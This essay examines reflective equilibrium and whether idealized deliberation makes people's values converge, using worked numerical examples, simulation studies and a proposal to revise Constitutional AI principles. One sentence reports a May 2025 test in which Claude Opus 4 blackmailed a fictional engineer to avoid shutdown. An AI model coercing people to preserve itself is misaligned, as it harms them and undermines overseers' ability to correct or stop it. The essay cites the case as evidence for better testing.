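The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method of reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a person's views. Suppose a man raised in a cult is convinced, when he is calm and has nothing to gain, that outsiders deserve no honesty. He finds principles that fit this judgment and adjusts his less confident opinions until all his views fit together. He has followed the method carefully, but we would still not think he was justified in lying to his neighbours.

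Defenders reply that the method first discards judgments that come from haste, fear, self-interest or pressure. This would remove some of the cult member's opinions, but perhaps not the worst, because he can hold an opinion without haste or fear if he grew up with it. We could make the filter stricter and admit only reasonable judgments, but then most of the justification would happen before the method began. *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, whose title answers that of Kelly and McGrath's article, argues against preselecting considered judgments at all.

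Background theories are a better defence. The cult member might learn from the psychology of persuasion that he would have trusted any leader he grew up with, and from the history of other cults that people who contradict him were just as certain. This evidence doesn't depend on his moral judgments, so he can't dismiss it just for conflicting with them, though he might dismiss it because outsiders wrote it. The defence works only if he accepts some ordinary standards of evidence and his restriction lets him see this material, since a cult that controls its members' reading can produce very stable equilibria.

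Brophy also reports the reply that people can compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much each explains and how well it fits the facts. This comparison would count against the cult member's views if they rest on false beliefs about outsiders, but it would help much less in choosing between the views of an altruist and an egoist who agree about all the facts.

A more modest defence is that nobody has a better method. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Anyone who calls the cult member's starting point bad is also relying on moral judgments. This is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that the result is justified. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) distinguishes a state a person's beliefs may be in from the method for reaching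 it and from the theory that beliefs in that state are justified. The cult member is a problem mainly for the theory, because he could still do better by using the method than by refusing to examine his opinions.

If a person's verdict determines what he should value, no independent moral truth can make his starting judgments bad. But they can still be bad by other standards he accepts. For example, he may despise anyone whose opinions come from indoctrination without noticing that his own do. Wide reflective equilibrium is well suited to finding such conflicts. It can't help if he approves of indoctrination, and I doubt that any test based on his own attitudes could.

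### Revising the principles behind a language model

Brophy proposes using wide reflective equilibrium to improve how developers train large language models. In one existing method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy thinks developers have come close to wide reflective equilibrium without saying so. They start with a huge collection of human writing, full of conflicting moral opinions, then filter it, introduce principles, test how the model behaves and repeat the process.

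Brophy thinks this process allows revision in only one direction. He describes the written principles as fixed while it runs. The model may interpret them flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court interprets a constitution it can't amend, but a bad result leads to changes in the model and not in the principles. He wants bad results to count against the principles as well. If testers found that a rule about honesty made a model needlessly cruel to grieving people, for example, the developers would have to consider whether the rule was wrong. He also rejects placing a rigid set of rules above a language model, but would accept rules in that role if they carried a lot of weight and remained open to revision.

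He argues, in part, that checking a model's answers under ordinary conditions is not enough. He cites a May 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. He accepts that the comparison with a reflecting person is imperfect, since language models may lack consciousness and real understanding. He offers the method as a guide for developers and critics.

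The proposal seems strongest if people supply the considered judgments. If a developer asked a model whether it endorses the principles it was trained on, its approval would be weak evidence, for the reason Carlsmith gives. Its objections would be more informative because they would go against its training. The developer could also show the principles, with examples of what they lead to, to people who had no part in writing them.

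## Testing whether different starting points reach the same values

Several different restrictions can each be self-ratifying, so self-ratification doesn't show that a deliberator would have reached the same verdict from another starting point. A designer could check this by running the process several times and comparing the verdicts. The runs could differ in the starting restriction, in the order in which the deliberator learns the same things, or in whose deliberator it is.

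In the invented example, the verdict changes in all three cases.

| What differs | Runs | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| First restriction | A rule requiring previews; a ban on reading about persuasion | 0.8; 0.2 |
| Order of learning | Report, novel, history; novel, report, history | 0.8; 0.3 |
| Person | The altruist; a neighbour who starts at 0.4 (both read the report first) | 0.8; 0.4 |

Only the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 shows path dependence, because both of those deliberators read all three texts. The deliberator that ends at 0.2 never reads the report, so its verdict might differ just because it knows less.

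A neighbour reaching a different verdict is the least troubling of these, because if a person's own verdict determines what that person should value, two people can differ without either being wrong. Disagreement between people matters more for a proposal like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI acts for everyone and needs their wishes to agree. Path dependence is a problem even for a theory about one person, because the theory gives him two answers and no way to choose between them. And if the verdict depends on the first restriction, whoever wrote that restriction has partly decided what someone else should value.

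Order matters in the example because the novel wipes out whatever the altruist gained from earlier reading if he reads it unprepared. If every text instead added a fixed amount, as the history does, he could read them in any order and reach the same total. After that loss, he could get back from 0.3 to 0.8 by reading five more histories like the first, but he would have to choose them himself, and at 0.3 he has much less reason to want to.

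### When a gap is sure to close

Suppose one deliberator starts at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and every text moves its reader a fifth of the way towards some weight m. A reader at v moves to

v + 0.2(m − v) = 0.8v + 0.2m

Both readers add the same 0.2m, so each text shrinks the gap between them to 0.8 of its previous size, whatever m is. After n texts the gap is 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.2 after five texts and 0.06 after ten, and approaches zero as n grows. This holds even if m differs from text to text and the texts push in opposite directions, as long as both readers read the same texts in the same order.

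After ten texts, only about 11% of a deliberator's original weight carries through to the result, and the rest of the result comes from the texts. The two deliberators agree because their starting values barely affect the result. Someone who wanted a verdict that was recognizably his own might prefer a process that preserved more of the initial difference between them.

The order of the texts can still matter. Suppose a deliberator at 0.8 reads one text that pushes towards 0.9 and another that pushes towards 0.3. In that order, it moves to 0.82 and then to 0.716. In the opposite order, it moves to 0.7 and then to 0.74. Later texts have more influence because fewer texts follow to dilute their effect. So a process can make different people's values converge and still leave those values dependent on what each person read last.

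The gap also has to shrink by the same fraction at each step, or at least by a fraction that doesn't keep falling. If it shrank by a quarter at the first step, a ninth at the second, a sixteenth at the third and so on, it would keep getting smaller but never fall below half its original size. Two deliberators that started 0.6 apart would remain at least 0.3 apart. Something like this could happen if people grow more attached to their principles as they reflect, since each new text would then move them less than the one before.

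A 1962 theorem by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees convergence for beliefs under weaker conditions. It concerns two people who watch the same endless series of observations and revise their beliefs by conditionalization. If neither assigns probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of later observations will become arbitrarily close.

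For example, suppose two people disagree about how often relief projects succeed. One expects 50% to succeed but has very little evidence. The other expects 80% to succeed and holds this view about as firmly as someone who had seen ten projects. They then watch 100 projects, of which 60 succeed. Their estimates move to about 60% and 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 2. A third person who is certain that the rate is 90% will never change his estimate, because he has ruled out every other rate.

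The theorem helps resolve a disagreement about values when it rests on a disagreement about facts. Fred and someone who knew about box B would soon want the same box. But two people can agree about what every relief project will achieve and still give different weights to the people it helps. The theorem also concerns forecasts of what both people will observe, so if two moral theories predict exactly the same observations, further observation won't lead their supporters to agree.

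### Readers who choose their own evidence

A deliberator that sets its own restrictions breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because it decides what to observe. Two such deliberators may soon read different things. In the earlier model, suppose one reads only texts that push towards 0.9 and the other only texts that push towards 0.3. The gap between their values approaches 0.6, even if those values were identical at the start.

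Even deliberators who sample widely and patiently before they settle on a source may not avoid this. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop learns about a price only by charging it, just as a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it. Rothschild proved that a shop following the best possible plan may still settle permanently on the worse price. This can happen if the shop has an unlucky run with the better price, reasonably switches, and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. Two shops in identical markets can therefore end up charging different prices.

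The altruist could make the same mistake with his reading. Suppose he knows from long experience that 45% of the texts from a familiar source teach him something useful. For an unfamiliar source the rate is 60%, but he doesn't know that. He starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so he expects 50% and tries a text from the unfamiliar source. If it is useless, his estimate falls to one third, which is below 45%. If he thinks only about the next text, he then goes back to the familiar source. Nothing he reads there changes his estimate of the unfamiliar one, so he never returns to it.

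The first text is useless 40% of the time, so at least 40% of identical copies of the altruist permanently give up the better source. Others give up later, after a run of mixed results, bringing the total to roughly 60%. All the copies began with the same values, beliefs and rule for choosing, and they split into two groups because some were unlucky.

A designer could reduce the problem by requiring the altruist to read twenty texts from each new source before rejecting it. His estimate would then fall below 45% only if eight or fewer of the twenty were useful, which would happen about 6% of the time. This rule works well if a bad text can only waste his time, but it is a bad rule if one of the twenty might be the egoist novel. Caution about corrupting information makes convergence harder here, because a deliberator that avoids risky sources also misses the evidence about which sources are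 safe.

### Simulated reflection

Mathematics can show when convergence is guaranteed, but real deliberation is unlikely to meet such neat conditions. Some philosophers have therefore simulated it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, describe a simulated person with a set of commitments, meaning sentences the person accepts, and a theory made up of principles. A score Z measures how good the combination is:

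Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account is how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a theory implies many sentences from few principles. Faithfulness is how much the person keeps of her initial commitments. The weights α add up to 1. She picks the theory with the best score given her commitments, then the commitments with the best score given her theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

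The process always stops, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations. But it can stop in different places. In one of their examples, a person accepts five judgments and could adopt either of two rival principles. Principle P implies judgments 1, 2 and 3 but contradicts 4. Principle Q implies 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 2. Her commitments don't favour either principle.

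The program breaks the tie at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, it picks Q and keeps judgment 1 as a separate principle. The person gives up judgment 2, which Q contradicts. She then finds that her theory would be simpler without judgment 1, so she drops it as a principle and later stops accepting it. If the tie had gone the other way, she could have ended with P, rejected judgment 4 and had no opinion about 5. Both results get the highest possible score. Even if she starts with the same judgments and makes no mistakes, the way the tie is broken may determine whether she keeps or rejects a judgment.

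In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel used the same model to find out how common this is. He generated 13,000 sets of seven sentences, linked by random arguments, and gave each set two random starting points. He looked at runs that reached what he calls full equilibrium, in which the score is as high as possible and the commitments exactly match the theory's consequences, reasoning that disagreement that arises only because some people reflected badly isn't a fault of the method.

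| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does one starting point lead to a single full equilibrium? | Yes for 10,440 of the 13,621 starting points that reach any (77%) |
| Do two starting points lead to the same one? | Yes for 648 of the 2,444 pairs in which each leads to exactly one (27%) |
| Can two people combine their commitments without contradiction? | 7% of pairs before reflection, 31% after |

Reflection brings people closer together in this model but usually leaves them with different views. It can also drive them apart, as it did for the 17% of pairs whose commitments were compatible at the start but incompatible at the end. This can happen when the only theory that fits both people's commitments is very complicated, and each of them prefers a simpler theory that contradicts the other's.

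Freivogel also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For 30 sets of sentences, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, 870 of these reached full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different results. But every sentence in all 30 sets was accepted in at least one result and rejected in at least one other. So a person starting from a given set of commitments could almost never defend whichever sentence they liked, though each sentence could be defended from some set of commitments.

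Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because people who discover that they disagree can treat that as a reason to think again. He takes his results to support a pluralist view, on which several equilibria can be justified. This seems a fair conclusion for a theory of justification, but it is less satisfying for someone who hoped that reflection would pick out one set of values as theirs.

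The figures may also make agreement look more common than it is. Only about half of the starting points reached full equilibrium, and the 27% counts only pairs in which both people reached exactly one full equilibrium. The 648 pairs that agreed are about 5% of the original 13,000. But real people who grow up in the same society share many more starting commitments than random pairs do, and Freivogel found that people who started closer together tended to finish closer together.

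Much of the agreement comes from the preference for systematic theories. With a weight of 0.55 on systematicity, 57% of pairs ended up compatible. With 0.10 on systematicity and 0.44 on faithfulness, only 23% did. A designer could therefore get more agreement by giving every deliberator a stronger preference for simplicity, but that agreement would be mostly the designer's doing. Carlsmith's earlier question about simple values also suggests that a person may have no reason to give up a judgment he cares about for the sake of simplicity.

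For a step-by-step scheme, an even more important limit is that the people in this model never learn anything. They have every sentence and argument from the start, and path dependence comes only from random tie-breaking. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when someone reads a persuasive novel before a report about persuasion. They also use only seven sentences, while a realistic moral question can involve more than a hundred. The number of possible positions is 3 to the power of the number of sentences, and Freivogel expects this growth to create more ties and more results.

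In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which another case may differ from the central one. When a principle conflicts with a person's intuition about a case, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case or change the tolerance.

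An example shows how two people who start with the same principle can diverge. Suppose we describe each case in which someone might have a duty to help by four yes-or-no features: whether the victim is nearby, whether the need is urgent, whether helping is easy, and whether nobody else can help. Both people believe that one must help in the case YYYN (near, urgent, easy, but others could help) and in any case that differs from it in one feature. They then meet NYYY, in which the victim is far away, the need is urgent, helping is easy, and nobody else can help. Both feel that they must help, but this case differs from YYYN in two features, so their principle doesn't cover it.

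The first person changes her central case to NYYN and the second changes hers to YYYY. Each change is the smallest that brings the new case under the principle. They then consider another case, YYNY, in which a nearby person needs urgent and expensive help that nobody else can give. Neither has any intuition about this case, so they apply their principles. YYNY differs from NYYN in three features and from YYYY in only one, so the first person says there is no duty to help and the second says there is. They disagree even though they started with the same principle, had the same intuitions, and met the same cases in the same order.

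Baumgaertner and Lassiter used cases with five features, which allow 128 equilibria besides the two trivial ones that accept everything or reject everything. Two people who each reached one of these 128 at random would agree less than 1% of the time. Shared intuitions, shared starting principles and similar ways of handling conflicts all limit how far people diverge, but people can still reach different equilibria even when they have much of this in common. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because people influence one another, and not just because each person reflects well alone.

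They chose assumptions that make it easy for each person to reach an equilibrium, and argue that real people would find agreement even harder. This argument doesn't hold for all of their assumptions. In their model, nobody changes her mind about a case she has accepted or rejected. This helps each person settle, but it may also make early differences permanent. Someone who could reconsider YYNY after meeting a few similar cases might well change her verdict and agree with the other person again.

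A researcher could use language models for a test closer to the altruist's situation, because the models can read actual texts. The researcher could start copies of one model with the same written principles, give them the same texts in different orders, and let each copy revise its principles as it read. If the copies ended up with very different principles, reading order would matter for at least one kind of learner that handles real arguments. Agreement between the copies would be weaker evidence about people, since the copies share their training and might return to the opinions it gave them. A model might also rewrite its principles without changing what it would do, so the researcher would have to test its choices as well.

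### Living with several verdicts

Carlsmith thinks convergence is possible and worth hoping for, but he doesn't count on it. A person might meet someone who loves the Stoics, move with her to the distant city where she works, read Seneca and make new friends. A different chance meeting would have given him different values. Perhaps more time, information and careful checking would remove the influence of such accidents, or every idealized version of a person might still carry traces of its own history.

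If the verdicts do differ, Carlsmith suggests that we may be able to tolerate it. Many useful words are vague, and there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. The verdicts may also agree about a lot. Hardly any of a person's idealized selves will want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. And the person may have reason to prefer what any of those selves would choose over what he would choose now, knowing less.

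The altruist's runs are an example of this kind of partial agreement. Suppose he should help someone whenever his weight on altruism, multiplied by the benefit to that person, is greater than the cost to himself. His possible verdicts include weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If the benefit is ten times the cost, he should help at any weight above 0.1, which covers all three. If the benefit is only twice the cost, he should help at 0.8 but not at 0.3 or 0.2. He can act with some confidence in the clearest cases, and those may be the ones that matter most. But the cases where the verdicts differ could still determine what he does with most of his income.

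In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor separates two kinds of causes of differing verdicts. Some are pitfalls, which a careful person could avoid in principle. For instance, attackers might simulate someone's reflection to find ways of influencing its result, or a person might get so tired of a strange environment that he locks in some values just to be finished. Others are judgment calls that nobody can avoid, such as how much company to have while reflecting, since no amount is neutral. Someone who reflects alone for years may become lonely and bored, which could affect his conclusions, but if he brings friends, he may become more sympathetic to their values.

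Reading the novel unprepared is a pitfall in this sense. Every order that puts the report before the novel ends at 0.8, so a single rule requiring the report to be read before the novel removes all the path dependence in the example. This is encouraging for modest restrictions, but the numbers are invented and assume that the history has the same effect wherever it comes in the order. A designer who found path dependence in a real deliberator should look for a rule like this before concluding that the person has no single set of values.

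Judgment calls are harder to remove. Gloor mentions Wei Dai's suggestion that competition shapes much of human discussion, since people want to seem clever, loyal or successful. Without competition, people might reflect more honestly, but they might also adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary circumstances. Even someone who ran the process both with and without competition couldn't tell which result was correct unless they already had another standard.

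Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when their beliefs and psychology don't determine a unique set of values as theirs. One sign is that small changes in the reflection process lead the person to confidently adopt very different values. He accepts that this suggests something unreliable about the way people reflect, but he thinks a person who understands that this could happen may reasonably accept it. It becomes a problem if they would have reflected differently had they known, such as by forming some convictions earlier.

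He compares moral views to mountains in fog. If the fog cleared and revealed a single mountain, everyone who wanted to do good would climb it. If it revealed several, someone already climbing one would have no reason to come down just because other people preferred another. Similarly, a marathon runner need not worry that a sprinter has a different idea of fitness. This is a good answer to an altruist who learns that his neighbour's verdict is 0.4. It is a weaker answer if his own copies end at 0.8 and 0.3, because unlike the runner, who knows which sport he has chosen, the altruist has just learned that he might have chosen either verdict depending on which book he opened first.

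In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider whether whole societies will converge. The essay follows an earlier one arguing that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They warn against inferring from this that such a future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed to make them. Similarly, people might reach a very good future if enough of them agreed on what to aim at.

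Agreement alone would not be enough to reach a near-best future. In a summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill explains that future decision-makers would also have to avoid all major moral mistakes and want to act on what they had learned. He and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen. If there is an objectively correct moral view, it may be so alien that it doesn't motivate people. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to arrive at the same very specific ones. The second possibility is closer to the theories behind an idealized deliberator, which hold that nothing outside the deliberators makes their values converge.

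Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. People with different values often care most about different things, so each side can give up what matters less to it. An altruist who wants to end famines and a neighbour who wants to protect old forests could each support the other's project and both do better than if they fought. But someone may threaten to destroy what others value to get a better bargain, which could cancel the gains or leave everyone worse off.

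Trade works better for disagreements between people than for disagreements between one person's possible verdicts. The altruist and his neighbour both exist, and either can complain if the bargain is unfair. The altruist's copies could also divide his income between their aims, but a copy that had read the novel unprepared would get a share too. He first needs to decide whether that copy's verdict deserves any respect, and the copies can't settle that by bargaining.

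### When everyone has read the same novel

In the altruist's example, it would be disastrous for a designer to choose whichever process produces the most convergence, even if convergence is good news. The altruist starts at 0.8 and his neighbour at 0.4.

| Order of reading | Altruist's verdict | Neighbour's verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, novel, history | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Novel, report, history | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

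When they read the novel unprepared, they agree perfectly, because it erases the differences between their values. Any text powerful enough to overwrite people's values will also produce agreement, whatever values it replaces them with.

Carlsmith raises an extreme version of this worry. Some idea might take over every version of him on its way to full information, however carefully each tried to avoid that, leaving all his idealized selves in agreement but in some sense wrong. Gloor imagines a less exotic case, a story like Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* but persuasive to almost everyone. Shared evidence can mislead in the same way. Two people who get all their news about relief projects from one slanted newspaper, and trust it, may closely agree on how often projects succeed and both be wrong.

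Agreement is therefore better evidence when the deliberators reached it independently. Ten copies that have all read the same novel provide little more evidence than one. A designer could remove the novel from some of the runs and see whether those deliberators still reach 0.3. If they don't, the novel caused the agreement.

That still doesn't show that the agreement is bad. Suppose many people from different backgrounds come to condemn slavery after reading the testimony of people who escaped from it, while those who haven't read it remain divided. The testimony led the readers to agree by teaching them something the others didn't know, so nobody should conclude that it corrupted them.

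A more revealing test would have new readers study the methods of persuasion before reading the same text. Readers who know how a moving story works may trust some of the details less, but they should still be able to see from the testimony that slavery is cruel. The novel in the invented example fails this test, because the altruist and his neighbour no longer agree if they read the report first.
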